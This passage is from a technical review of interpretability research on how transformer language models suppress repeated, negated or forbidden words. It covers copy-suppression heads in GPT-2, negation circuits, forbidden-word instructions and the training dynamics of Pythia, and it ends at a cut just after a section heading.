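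People repeated "France", or the matching word in other examples, in 86 of 119 critical trials (72.3 percent) and 33 of 117 control trials (28.2 percent). Boguraev and colleagues ran similar tests on 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Models with more than about 400 million parameters, except Pythia-1.4B, generally repeated the word when it fit the context and not otherwise. In control trials, the smallest model tended to copy the last country listed, producing lists that ended in "Germany or Germany".

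The larger models must therefore use information about what a repeated word refers to. To see how, Boguraev and colleagues used sentences that linked one mention of France to physics and another to maths. They patched the state from each mention into a third "France" that could refer to either. The state from the physics mention made "physics" a more likely continuation, and the state from the maths mention did the same for "maths", so the two states carry different information even though the word is the same.

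They then looked at nine induction heads in Llama-2-7B that matter for copying. Where the model might repeat "France", these heads attended strongly to its second mention in the critical sentences but not in the controls. This suggests that the model avoids an unwanted repeat by not retrieving it in the first place.

However, the difference in attention has a simpler explanation. The critical context contains "Italy or France", so when the reply reaches "Italy or", an induction head can find the same words earlier and copy what followed. The control context has no "Italy or", so the head has nothing to match, whether or not a repeat would be redundant. In support of this, the heads were much less active when the context had "France or Italy" instead, while people showed no significant effect of word order. Boguraev and colleagues also didn't measure whether later heads lower the logit for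 "France" in the controls, so the model may use late suppression as well.

### What "not" does to an answer

With negation, a model must avoid a whole class of answers. The phrase "an animal that is not an amphibian" rules out frogs, newts and toads without naming any of them. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways a model could handle negation. It could promote animals in general and then suppress the amphibians. Or it could construct a representation of "not an amphibian" and use it to directly promote suitable answers, such as "mammal".

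Zhou and colleagues used 648 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they contained a negation. A model counted as correct if it scored the right answer above the wrong one. For the last column below, they stopped attention in the later layers from reading anything except the first and current tokens. They tried every layer as the starting point and report the best result for each model.

| Model | No negation | Negation | Negation, later attention restricted |
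|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 67.8% |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 96.3% | 45.2% | 65.9% |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 66.1% |
| OLMo-2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 68.7% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 64.2% |

Adding "not" shifted the models' two logits in the right direction in at least 95 percent of pairs, though often not far enough. The last column shows that some of the later attention makes the problem worse. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to heads that promote words associated with the negated term, such as "frog" for "amphibian", regardless of the "not".

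Zhou and colleagues traced how Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B process negation correctly. In Llama, attention in early layers carries information about "not" to the word it negates. Attention around layer 14 of 32 then brings the combined meaning to the last position. They decoded the attention outputs in layers 10 to 18 and had another language model check the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked tokens. For more than 80 percent of prompts, the highest-ranked tokens at one or more layers included something that fitted the negated phrase. For "not gas", for example, attention promoted "solid". For just over 30 percent of prompts, the lowest-ranked tokens included something related to the negated term.

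Zhou and colleagues conclude that construction matters more than suppression. Their measure may understate suppression, because a head could lower "frog" substantially without putting it among the ten lowest tokens in the vocabulary. But promotion and suppression both peak at layer 14, which is also evidence against a two-phase order. MLPs at around layers 17 to 25 then promote the correct answer further.

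In tests on closely related models, late attention lowers the logits of repeated cities in Yan and Jia's lists but promotes wrong answers after a negation. One possible reason is that a late head can attend to "Beijing" in the list and lower its logit, whereas the prompt with "not an amphibian" contains no "frog" to attend to.

### Forbidden words

An instruction such as "do not use the word Paris" puts the unwanted answer in the prompt. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 questions and incomplete sentences with one-word answers, such as the capital of France, and told it not to use the expected answer. The model used the forbidden word in 5 percent of samples when that answer was unlikely without the instruction, and in 44 percent when its probability without the instruction was at least 0.8.

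For these likely answers, the logit lens showed almost no sign of the forbidden word until about layer 22 of 28 (Rana numbers the layers from 0 to 27). When the model went on to avoid the word, the word's probability peaked around layer 25 and then fell to an average of 0.22. When the model failed, the probability kept rising and reached 0.86. Without the instruction, the probability ended at about 0.93 in both groups. Of these controlled tasks, this one looks most like promote-then-suppress.

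The contributions to the forbidden word's logit in the last layer complicate the picture.

| | MLP | Attention | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model avoids the word | +9.66 | −1.18 | +8.48 |
| Model uses the word | +12.43 | −0.78 | +11.65 |

Attention lowers the forbidden word's logit, but even in successful cases the layer as a whole raises it by 8.5. The word's probability therefore probably falls because other words gain more. Successes and failures differ by 3.17 logits, of which weaker promotion by the MLP accounts for 2.77 and stronger suppression by attention for only 0.40. As in Yan and Jia's lists, the MLP may be promoting the word less in response to what attention has written, but the attribution can't show whether it is.

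Rana's patching experiment gives better evidence that the instruction takes effect late. Rana replaced the residual stream at the last position, after a given layer, with the one from the run without the instruction, which should undo any suppression up to that layer. In the cases where the model had avoided the word, doing this after layer 25 raised the word's probability by no more than 0.07, though the last two layers could still attend to the instruction and suppress the word again. The rise was 0.24 after layer 26. It was 0.38 after layer 27, the last layer, where the replacement restores the answer the model would have given without the instruction. Most of the suppression therefore takes place in layers 26 and 27. Replacing one layer's attention output changed the probability by at most 0.10, so no single attention layer explains the effect.

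An earlier study seems to find the reverse order. In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) disabled individual heads after an instruction not to mention a word. Heads in layers 0 to 7 tended to suppress the word. Heads in layers 8 to 16 had mixed effects, and some made the word much more likely. Layers after about 20 had little effect. But disabling an early head also changes what later layers do with its output. If an early head passes on the words "do not" and a late head uses them to lower the forbidden word's logit, disabling the early head will make it look as if the early head did the suppressing. These results can therefore show which heads the suppression depends on, but not in which layer the logit falls.

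Even when a model leaves a forbidden concept out of its answer, the concept can still be detected in its internal activations. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to detect concepts such as knives or white bears in a model's residual stream. Llama-3.1-8B named the concept in 48.3 percent of its answers when told to include it and in none when told to avoid it. Yet the probes gave forbidden concepts much higher scores than concepts the prompt didn't bring up, and only somewhat lower scores than concepts the model had to include. The scores followed the same order in Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B when the prompt described the forbidden concept without naming it.

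Some of this is unsurprising, because the main comparisons average over all the tokens, including the instruction that mentions the concept. A test on the last token alone is more relevant to the next word. In that test, the concept was easiest to detect in layers 1 to 4 and faded in later layers, with a peak average score of 0.67 when the concept was forbidden and 0.39 when it was absent. These layers are much earlier than those where Rana observed promotion, and a concept can be detectable without having a high logit. Ramnauth and Scassellati note that their evidence is correlational and doesn't show whether the model uses the information to obey. Gurnee and colleagues' experiment, which removed the direction for "France", gives causal evidence that a model can use such information to obey.

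### Which tasks share the two-phase order

| Task | Source of the candidates | How the model avoids the item | Promote, then suppress? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two names, GPT-2 Small | Prompt | Mainly by steering attention away before copying | Mostly no |
| Two names, GPT-2 Medium | Prompt | By steering, and by lowering the repeated name's logit late | Partly |
| Laundry List | Prompt | By steering attention to the missing object | No sign of it |
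| Sudoku | Training | By lowering illegal digits before the final boost | No |
| Repeated "France" | Prompt | Copying heads don't attend to it | Late suppression untested |
| Negation | Training | Mainly by promoting a suitable answer, with some suppression in the same layers | Mostly no |
| Forbidden word | Training | By weaker promotion and some subtraction in the last layers | Partly |

In the tasks with lists of cities and forbidden words, the model recalls the unwanted answer from training, and the same word is also in the prompt. Late layers can then suppress the recalled answer, and a late head can read the word in the prompt. When the model has to copy its answer from the prompt, it can avoid the wrong one more directly by not attending to it. This isn't a strict rule, since the late head in GPT-2 Medium suppresses a name in a task where the model could also steer attention away from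 it.

Researchers also tested the tasks on different models, from GPT-2 Small to Qwen2.5-7B, so the type of task may not be the real cause. A better comparison would use one model and the same cities in two prompts. In the first, the model would choose the missing city from a list of five, and in the second, it would name another city from memory. If the source of the answer matters, late attention should subtract more from the already used cities in the second prompt than in the first.

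## Weights of an attention head that suppresses copies

In GPT-2 Small, a few attention heads lower the logits of the names they attend to. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studies the most prominent of these heads, L10H7, on ordinary web text rather than on a single task. L10H7 is head 7 of layer 10, counting from 0, so it is in the second-last of the model's 12 layers. The paper gives the most complete description of a suppressing component, based partly on the head's weights, which are the same for every prompt.

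They call L10H7 a negative head, meaning it mainly reduces the model's confidence in particular tokens. Such heads are rare; most heads raise the logits of the tokens they attend to.

### "All's fair in love and"

The proverb "All's fair in love and" should end with "war". McDougall and colleagues describe what happens in three steps:

1. Earlier layers predict "love", a word that is already in the text.
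2. At the last position, L10H7 attends back to "love".
3. L10H7 lowers the logit of "love", which lets "war" overtake it.

In *All's Fair in Love and Love*, a blog post about the study, McDougall, Conmy and Rushing report that the model ends the proverb with a second "love" when they ablate the head.

Because of the second step, promotion has to come before suppression. A head computes its query from the residual stream at the current position, and L10H7's query matches "love" when the stream already favours "love" as the next token. If no earlier layer had promoted "love", the head would attend to it much less. A head that attended to every item in a list regardless of the model's prediction could suppress a repeat that no layer had promoted.

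The two-name task provides causal evidence for this trigger. When a sentence names John and Mary and then has Mary give something to the other person, the name movers promote "John", and L10H7 then attends more to "John" than to "Mary". McDougall and colleagues replaced the name movers' input to L10H7 and a second negative head, L11H10, with outputs from other sentences. The gap in attention between the two names fell to 0.08 for L10H7 and 0.0006 for L11H10. When they instead strengthened the direction for the correct name in the query, both heads attended more to that name. The negative heads reduce the model's preference for the correct answer, "John", but not enough to change its choice.

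To see how common this behaviour is, researchers sampled from the 5 percent of predictions in web text where L10H7 mattered most. These predictions account for half of the head's benefit to the model. In 80 percent of the sample, a word from the text was among the ten leading predictions before the head acted, among the two tokens the head attended to most, and among the ten tokens it suppressed most. For example, after "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", the head suppresses a second "Adobe", and the correct next word is "passwords".

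### Two tables computed from the weights

A head's weights form two matrices. W_QK determines where the head attends, and W_OV determines what it writes after attending there. McDougall and colleagues multiplied each by matrices that represent the vocabulary:

output product = U · W_OV · E

attention product = U · W_QK · E

U is the model's output matrix. E has one column per token, holding the first MLP layer's output for that token alone. GPT-2 Small depends on this output more than on the token's original vector. Deleting the original vector just after the first MLP layer slightly improved the model's predictions.

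Each product is a square table with about 50,000 rows and columns. In the output product, the column for "love" lists what the head adds to every token's logit if it attends only to "love". In the attention product, the row for "love" lists the attention score the head gives to every token that could appear in the text if earlier layers predict "love". If the head suppresses copies, the diagonal entries, which pair each token with itself, should be strongly negative in the output product and the largest in their rows in the attention product.

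Suppose the head divides its attention between "love" and the first word of the text, and lowers the logit of "love" by 6 if it attends only to "love".

| | Earlier layers predict "love" | Earlier layers predict something else |
|---|---|---|
| Attention score for "love" | 5 | 0 |
| Attention score for the first word | 2 | 2 |
| Attention weight on "love" | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| Added to the logit for "love" | −5.7 | −0.7 |

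The word "love" is in the text in both columns, but the head lowers its logit substantially only when earlier layers predict it.

In the real output product, the diagonal entry was among the ten most negative in its column for 84.70 percent of tokens, compared with about 0.02 percent expected by chance. It was in the lowest 5 percent of its column for 98.86 percent of tokens. The exceptions were mostly function words such as "of", "the" and "their", which a text has to repeat often. On web text, when L10H7 gave a token more than 10 percent of its attention, that token was among the ten it suppressed most in 78.24 percent of cases.

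In the attention product, the diagonal entry was the largest in its row for 95.72 percent of tokens. GPT-2 Small uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to score them at the end, so a head that matched identical words might produce the same result. To check, McDougall and colleagues replaced U with E, so that the query represented an input word instead of a predicted one. The diagonal then stood out much less. L10H7 therefore matches the word the model is about to write, whereas a duplicate-token head matches the one it has just read.

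### An ablation that keeps only copy suppression

The weight products describe an idealised case in which the query holds one predicted token and each earlier position holds one word. To measure how much of L10H7's behaviour on real text fits the description, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else the head does. Their copy-suppression-preserving ablation applies two filters:

- **Attention filter.** It keeps what the head reads from the 5 percent of tokens in the text that the logit lens rates most likely to come next. It replaces what the head reads elsewhere with an average.
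- **Output filter.** From each kept token, it retains only the part of the output that lies along that token's own row of U, and only if that part is negative. Attending to "love" can then only push down in the direction for "love".

They compared the model's predictions before and after with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if two sets of probabilities are identical:

D = Σ p · log(p / q)

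Here p is a token's normal probability, q is its probability after the ablation, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The share of the head's effect that the filters preserve is

share preserved = 1 − (average D with the filters) / (average D with mean ablation)

If mean ablation of the head changes the predictions by 0.100 on average and the two filters together change them by 0.0231, the filters preserve 1 − 0.231, or 76.9 percent, of the head's effect. This is the reported figure. The attention filter alone preserved 95.2 percent and the output filter alone 81.1 percent. On the 1 percent of predictions where removing the head mattered most, the two filters together preserved 88.1 percent.

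The 76.9 percent covers only the head's direct effect on the logits. Most of L10H7's effect on the model's accuracy is direct, but some passes through later components. The figure also depends on the choice of KL divergence as the measure. KL divergence gives little weight to unlikely tokens, so it can miss a change that makes an unlikely correct token even less likely. McDougall and colleagues repeated the calculation with the loss, which is minus the log-probability of the correct token. The filters preserved 82 percent of the head's net effect on the loss, but only 45 percent when every change counted as positive, so that improvements and harms could not cancel out. L10H7 helped on average, but it made predictions worse almost as often as it made them better.

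L10H7 scored highest, but the procedure also preserved more than half of the effect of many other late heads, so a high score is less distinctive than it looks.

A larger gap is that the attention filter doesn't explain how the head arrives at its attention weights, because it selects tokens but keeps the weights the model computed for them. When McDougall and colleagues recomputed the attention to each token using only that token's own direction in the residual stream, they preserved just 25 percent of the effect. Including the directions of related words and fitting a scale and an offset for each token raised this to 61 percent. The worst remaining failures mostly involved capitalised words.

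The query must therefore use something besides the predicted token's direction, which has not been identified. In the two-name task, this unknown part was slightly more important than the token's direction. The name movers write both parts, so suppression in that task still depends on the heads that promote the name. It is less certain that promotion comes before suppression in text where nobody has traced the unknown part to its source.

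### Related words

L10H7 also suppresses words that resemble the one it attends to. In 42 percent of the cases with strong attention, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed, but another token was suppressed more. In 90 percent of those cases, the two tokens differed in capitalisation, a leading space, the plural or how the model had split the word, or they shared a root. For example, the head suppressed "prison" when it attended to "prisons", and "wrapping" when it attended to "Wrap".

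Related words have similar vectors, which explains part of this. The average cosine similarity was only 0.52 (1 means the same direction), and McDougall and colleagues conclude that similarity isn't the whole explanation. Zhou and colleagues saw a comparable effect in their negation task, where middle attention layers suppressed "Europeans" and "european" when the prompt negated "Europe".

This breadth helps avoid repeats, because "Paris" with a leading space and "Paris" without one are different tokens. A head that suppressed only exact matches could miss a repeat that differs by the leading space.

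### Self-repair

In the two-name task, removing the heads that promote "John" leaves the negative heads with nothing to suppress. They then stop lowering the score for "John", which accounts for part of the self-repair.

McDougall and colleagues removed the name movers in layer 9 of GPT-2 Small and measured how much each later component added to the gap between the two names' logits, before and after. A component's share of the repair is

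share = (contribution after − contribution before) / sum of these changes over all later components

For example, a negative head whose contribution goes from −2 to −0.5 has a change of +1.5. L10H7 and L11H10 together accounted for 39 percent of the repair. Backup heads instead attend more to the correct name when the name movers stop promoting it, and they raise its logit.

Negative heads also compensate for each other. When L10H7 suppresses a word, the model predicts it less strongly, so L11H10 suppresses it less. Removing L10H7 makes L11H10 suppress the word more.

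### Copy-suppressing heads in other models

McDougall and colleagues computed the attention product for every head in GPT-2 Medium. The two heads that stood out most were among the three that suppressed the correct name most strongly in the two-name task. They also found weaker copy suppression in the Pythia models. In larger models, they found no head that matched the description as closely as L10H7, although several heads in Llama models had weights that tend to reverse their input.

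In each of three fully trained Pythia models, *Copying Before Suppression* identified the head whose removal most weakened the model's preference for the correct name over the repeated one.

| Model | Head | Attention to the second mention of the repeated name | Direct effect on that name's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | L8H9 | 0.934 | −6.22 |
| Pythia-410M | L12H12 | 0.336 | −2.10 |
| Pythia-1B | L11H0 | 0.527 | −7.27 |

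These heads attend to the repeated name and lower its logit, which matches the second and third steps. In this task, L10H7 mostly lowers the logit of the correct name, because the name movers are promoting that name. The measurements don't show whether the Pythia heads respond to a prediction or only to the repetition.

Earlier researchers found that strengthening certain heads, including L10H7, made models answer "English" more often when given the prompt "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is". One group described them as heads for recalling facts. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, tested that description in GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B. When the prompt stated the true fact instead, strengthening the heads could suppress that too. They concluded that the heads suppress copying in general. Lists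 require this general suppression, because the model has to avoid repeating "Beijing" even though it is a true answer.

Wiegman and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, conclude instead that the same kind of heads discourage the copying of false statements and encourage the copying of true ones. Such heads would encourage a model to repeat "Beijing". The weights of L10H7 support general suppression, because the output product is negative for almost every token and doesn't depend on whether a sentence is true. Truth could still affect how strongly the head attends to a word, or what else the state at that word contains. The results may also depend on the test, since Dotsinski and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, found that the effectiveness of interventions on these heads varied with the model, prompt structure,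 subject area and task.

Campregher and colleagues also found that the heads' behaviour depended on the subject area, more so in the larger model. If this holds for Llama and Mistral, one head might suppress cities while another suppresses songs or films, and averaging over the three subject areas would hide the difference.

*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) examined questions whose answer changes when the prompt adds a negation. In Gemma 3-12B, a newer model, head L31H13 suppresses the original answer partly by attending to the answer tokens in the prompt. Restoring that contribution to its value without the negation made the original answer about 14 percent more likely and the alternative about 3 percent less likely. Restoring the full outputs of five selected heads undid 21.4 percent of the negation's effect on the gap between the answers, while restoring random sets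 of heads undid an average of 2.1 percent. L31H13 suppresses the answer in response to a negation, and the experiment doesn't show that a prediction of that answer is needed to trigger the suppression.

### Suppressing heads that barely read the word

A head can also lower a word's logit without attending to that word. Kim and Choi (2026), in *A balloon effect*, found such heads in Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B while studying how a hidden preference leaks into a model's output. They told a model that it loved an animal, such as the raven, and then asked it only to continue a list of numbers. The stated preference raised the logit of the animal's name even where the model should write a number.

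Kim and Choi traced this rise through the model. Heads in the early and middle layers copy information about the animal to the positions of the question. Together with the MLPs there, they form a store that later heads read. Some late heads use this store to promote the name, while a fixed set of other heads uses it to suppress the name. In Qwen, the four suppressing heads they list are all in the last two layers.

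To test whether these heads suppress the name, Kim and Choi replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from a run on the same text without the preference. This increased the rise in the name's logit to 111 to 127 percent of its normal size in Qwen and 103 to 110 percent in Llama. Replacing random heads gave 94 to 106 percent, so the evidence is clear in Qwen and weaker in Llama.

The suppressing heads took only 0 to 2 percent of their effect from the animal's name in the prompt. The second step that McDougall and colleagues describe, in which the head attends back to the word, is therefore almost entirely missing. The information originally comes from the word, but other components move it elsewhere before the suppressing heads read it.

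Some suppressing heads don't suppress copies, even in models that have heads for suppressing words in the prompt. Gao and Gao found their "brakes", heads that write against the label the model saw most recently, in the same two model families and sizes. Measurements of late suppression can't distinguish these kinds of head unless they also show where each head gets its information.

### Would the same mechanism work in a list?

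Yan and Jia found much of the pattern expected from copy suppression. At the second answer step, MLPs promote "Beijing", and late attention to the word "Beijing" lowers its logit. Because this reduction comes from attention to the position of that word, heads like those Kim and Choi described can't explain all of it.

In the proverb, GPT-2 Small predicts "love" by copying it from the text, while Llama can also predict "Beijing" by recalling it from training. A head like L10H7 should work the same way in both cases, because its query responds to the prediction regardless of its source. The head would need no information about lists or countries.

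The trigger for this suppression has not been tested in lists. Late heads in Llama might attend to "Beijing" because the model is about to repeat it, or because it follows a number in a list. One could test this by removing the promotion of Beijing from the information that late heads use to compute their queries, while leaving the word in the list. If the heads stopped attending to "Beijing", the model's prediction of that word would be the trigger. Otherwise, they would be suppressing repeats by another mechanism that doesn't need promotion to come first.

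The third answer step provides a further test because the model then has two cities to avoid. A head's attention weights add up to 1, so the more it attends to "Beijing", the less it can attend to "Shanghai". If predictions guide the head, it should attend most to whichever city the MLPs promote more strongly, and a second head could suppress the other. Yan and Jia's layer averages show the scores for both cities falling, but not how much each head contributes to suppressing each city.

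### Why models might form these heads

McDougall and colleagues offer three speculative explanations for why a model would promote a word in one layer and suppress it in another, which may seem wasteful.

The suppression may correct overconfidence. During training, the penalty for each prediction is minus the log-probability of the correct token. Raising a token's probability from 98 to 99 percent reduces the penalty by only 0.01 if the token is correct. If it is wrong and the correct token had the remaining 2 percent, the same change halves the correct token's probability and increases the penalty by 0.69. A head that tempers very confident predictions can therefore reduce the average penalty. L10H7's direct effect supports this explanation, since it makes GPT-2 Small less overconfident, while most other heads make it more so. But a head that formed for some other reason could have the same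 effect.

Another possibility is that the heads correct naive copying. A word that has appeared once in a text is more likely than usual to appear again, so early layers may learn to promote words already in the text. This usually helps, but after "All's fair in love and" it promotes "love" when the next word should be "war". A later head can learn to correct such failures. Function words fit this explanation because they are common in all texts, so one appearance of "of" barely changes the chance of another. They also fit the other two explanations, because their rows in the output matrix tend to be small.

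The remaining explanation applies to models that use the same matrix to embed tokens and to compute logits. In these models, a token's own embedding tends to raise that token's logit, which favors repeating the token immediately. Negative heads could cancel this effect. That might explain why the strongest examples are in GPT-2 models, but not why Pythia models, which use separate matrices, also have negative heads.

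McDougall and colleagues caution that what a head does in a finished model may not be the reason it formed. For example, it could have started suppressing related words later. They suggest examining checkpoints saved during training. If naive copying explains why negative heads form, they should appear as other heads begin to copy.

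## Copying and suppression during training

Each Pythia model has 154 training checkpoints, so researchers can check whether suppressing heads form when other heads begin to copy. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin tested checkpoints of Pythia-160M, 410M and 1B on the name task. The prompt mentions Mary once and John twice, and the model should answer "Mary". The researchers measured the logit difference, which is the correct name's logit minus the repeated name's.

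### A period below chance

An answer counted as correct if the correct name had the higher logit, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. All three models began near that level. Accuracy then fell to 0.317 in the 160M model and 0.293 in the 410M model at step 2000, and to 0.363 in the 1B model at step 1000. Each step covers about 2.1 million tokens, so step 2000 comes about 4.2 billion tokens into the 300-billion-token training run. All three later became almost perfect at the task.

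The models got better at predicting ordinary text throughout this period. On a fixed sample, the 160M model's loss fell from 3.73 at step 1000 to 2.68 at step 10,000.

However, the early models rarely wrote the wrong name. At its lowest point, the 160M model gave the repeated name an average probability of 2.4 percent and the correct name 1.2 percent. On 98.7 percent of prompts, its top prediction was neither name.

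### Early copying

To find where the wrong preference comes from, Dahiya and Blondin replaced the 160M model's residual stream at the second "John", in layers 3 to 5, with the one from a sentence that had "Alice" in that position. They also tried random vectors of the same length. The table shows how much each replacement changed the logit difference.

| Replacement at the second "John" | Step 2000 | End of training |
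|---|---|---|
| State from the "Alice" sentence | +0.953 | −4.123 |
| Random vector | +0.920 | −4.126 |

At step 2000, replacing the state at the second "John" with the "Alice" state raised the logit difference from −0.753 to 0.200, so the model preferred the correct name on average. At the end of training, the same replacement lowered it from 3.790 to −0.333. The original state therefore pushes the early model towards the wrong name and the finished model towards the correct one. Random vectors had almost the same effect as the "Alice" state, so the change comes from removing the original state, not from introducing "Alice". Replacing the state at the first "John", at "Mary" or at a neighbouring word never had opposite effects early and late in training.

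Dahiya and Blondin then looked for heads that favour the repeated name. In the 160M model at step 2000, they selected 21 of the 144 heads and replaced their outputs at the last position with averages from prompts in which no name repeats. This raised the logit difference by 0.804. The same test raised it by 0.285 in the 410M model and 0.381 in the 1B model. They measured these effects on names and sentence templates not used to calculate the averages. In another test on the 160M model, the selected heads had an effect of 1.092, while 200 sets of similar heads from the same layers had effects of at most 0.056.

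This shows that the heads push towards the wrong answer, but not that they copy it. To test copying, Dahiya and Blondin replaced only the value vectors that the heads read at the first "John" with those from a sentence that had a different name in that position. In the 160M model, the logit for "John" fell by 2.025 and the logit for the substituted name rose by 2.257. The heads therefore copy whichever name they read. The other two models showed the same pattern, with smaller changes.

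In the 160M model, two mentions of "John" together raised its logit by about 1.05 less than the sum of their separate effects. If the model also detected that the two names match and gave "John" an extra boost, the combined increase should have been larger than that sum.

An earlier workshop version of the study, *Detection Without Suppression*, trained linear probes on the state at the second mention. During the below-chance period, the probes classified the name as repeated or new with 99 percent accuracy, while the model chose the correct name only 41 percent of the time. Probes on a model with random weights reached about 89 percent, so most of this accuracy doesn't depend on what the model has learned. Still, information about the repetition is available before the model uses it to avoid the repeated name.

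### Tracing the suppressing head

In the finished 160M model, head L8H9 matters most for preferring the correct name. Replacing its output with an average lowers the logit difference from 3.790 to 1.131. Dahiya and Blondin traced this head back through the checkpoints. The last column below shows how far the head's output points along the repeated name's row of the output matrix. A negative value means the head lowers that name's logit.

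| Step | Attention to the second mention | Output along the repeated name's row |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.047 | −0.005 |
| 1,000 | 0.021 | −0.016 |
| 2,000 | 0.009 | −0.034 |
| 3,000 | 0.849 | −1.338 |
| 5,000 | 0.692 | −4.590 |
| 143,000 | 0.934 | −6.220 |

The head's attention rises from 0.0088 to 0.849 in a thousand steps, as the model's accuracy recovers. Its output seems to take longer to develop fully. At step 5000, the head attends to the repeat less than it did at step 3000, but its output against the repeat is more than three times as strong.

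Multiplying L8H9's output by 16 at step 2000 raised accuracy only from 0.317 to 0.363, so the head at that step isn't just a weaker version of what it becomes later in training.

Tracing a head backwards through training can miss other heads that suppressed the name early and later stopped. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) found similar turnover among induction heads in three models with about a billion parameters. The set of induction heads present when the behaviour first formed overlapped the final set by only about a third.

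Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, avoided this problem by searching for the important heads again at each checkpoint. In Pythia models, name movers emerged after about 2 to 8 billion tokens, and copy-suppressing heads emerged over the same period at varying speeds. The sharp change in L8H9, between 4.2 and 6.3 billion tokens, falls within that period. But they warn that the groups of heads their method finds are generally not meaningful at checkpoints where the model performs poorly, so their results can't be used to determine which heads were active during the below-chance period.

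### Transplanting the mature head

To test whether the early model mainly lacks what L8H9 learns later, Dahiya and Blondin copied the head's final weights into the same head at step 2000. They changed nothing else, so the head had to compute its attention and output from the early model's own residual stream. The logit difference rose from −0.753 to 0.849. They compared this gain with the full gap between the early and finished models:

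share of gap closed = (after − before) / (finished − before)

= (0.849 + 0.753) / (3.790 + 0.753)

= 1.602 / 4.543, or 35.3 percent

They did the same with the most important suppressing head in each of the other models.

| Model | Before | After transplant | Finished model | Gap closed | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | −0.753 | 0.849 | 3.790 | 35.3% | 0.317, 0.687 |
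| 410M | −0.702 | 1.876 | 3.093 | 67.9% | 0.293, 0.893 |
| 1B | −0.543 | 0.984 | 3.226 | 40.5% | 0.363, 0.810 |

As a control, transplanting eight random heads at once, excluding the suppressing head and the 20 heads that most directly promote the correct name, closed −4.7, 10.7 and 5.9 percent of the gap. Adding mature weights therefore doesn't help much in general. In the 410M model, transplanting the suppressing head along with eight heads that promote the correct name closed 88.1 percent, so recovery also depends on promoting the correct name more strongly.

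The transplant works because the early model already provides enough information for a mature head to find and suppress the repeated name. The transplant doesn't show what triggers L8H9, which might respond to the early copying of "John" or only to the name appearing twice. One could test this by removing the copying heads' output from the transplanted head's input and checking whether the head still attends to "John".

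### Other runs and other models

The below-chance period appears in all nine other 160M runs that Dahiya and Blondin examined, which differed in random seed, data order or initial weights. Accuracy at the lowest point averaged 27.7 percent. The period also appears with new names, new sentence templates and names that are two tokens long.

They also examined two GPT-2 models that Stanford researchers had trained independently. At step 1500, replacing the first MLP's output with its output from a prompt without a repeated name improved the logit difference by 1.123 in one model and 1.472 in the other. Replacing the output of the head that later became the suppressing head changed it by only about 0.002. By the end of training, both replacements lowered the logit difference, the head's by 1.928 and 1.506. The MLP's effect therefore appeared before the head's in both models, although the suppressing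 head was L10H10 in one and L10H7 in the other.

OLMo-1B, from another model family, had an accuracy of 0.437 at an early checkpoint. Replacing the state at the second mention raised its logit difference by only 0.045 at that checkpoint, but lowered it by 5.137 at the end of training.

These checks show that information about the repeated name often harms early models and helps later ones. They don't show that the same mechanism is responsible, because Dahiya and Blondin tested the copying heads only in Pythia-160M, 410M and 1B. They traced neither copying heads nor a suppressing head in OLMo.

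The study's capitals task, where the right answer repeats the first of two capitals, is closer to a list of cities. Accuracy fell from 0.567 at step 512 to 0.083 at step 3000, then recovered to 0.917. A head that later lowers the competing answer had almost no effect during the decline. Dahiya and Blondin didn't run the copying tests on this task. Both answers are in the prompt, so the model doesn't need to recall either.

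### Layer order and training order

*Copying Before Suppression* describes the order in which copying and suppression appear during training, whereas "promote-then-suppress" describes an order across layers within one prediction. This invented example shows what different layers contribute to the repeated name's logit at two training checkpoints.

| | Early checkpoint | Finished model |
|---|---|---|
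| Middle layers | +3 | +3 |
| Late layers | 0 | −5 |

In the last column, the name's logit rises and then falls across the layers within one prediction, so promotion comes before suppression. Comparing the columns shows the same order during training, with promotion present at the early checkpoint and suppression appearing later.

An ability that acts in later layers didn't necessarily develop later in training. A model could first learn to suppress repeated words in general and only later learn which cities are in France. Once trained, it would promote Paris in the middle layers and suppress it in the late layers, even though the suppression formed first. Yan and Jia studied only fully trained models, so their results don't show which ability came first.

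The order in which a model learns copying and suppression doesn't determine the order in which its layers perform them either. A model could first learn to copy names and later develop inhibition heads that act before the copying heads. In the finished model, the inhibition heads would steer attention away from "John" before any head had promoted it, so there would be no promotion to suppress.

In the 160M Pythia model, seven of the 21 early copying heads are in later layers than the suppressing head, L8H9. In the 410M model, 10 of the 17 copying heads are in later layers than the suppressing head. A head can't respond to what later layers write, so these suppressing heads can't be reacting to all the early copying. The finished models may be organised differently, because the copying heads' harmful effect shrinks during training and some of these heads change roles.

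A single attention layer is enough for suppression. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained tiny models without MLPs on a symbolic version of the name task with six names. A model with one layer and two heads solved it perfectly. One head mainly raises the logits of both names, while the other mainly raises the correct name's logit and lowers the repeated name's. For example, suppose "Mary" is correct and "John" is repeated. If the first head adds 3 to both logits and the second adds 3 to "Mary" and subtracts 3 from "John", the totals are 6 and 0. The heads work in parallel, so neither can use the other's output. Adhikari didn't study the order in which they formed.

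### Why suppressing heads form

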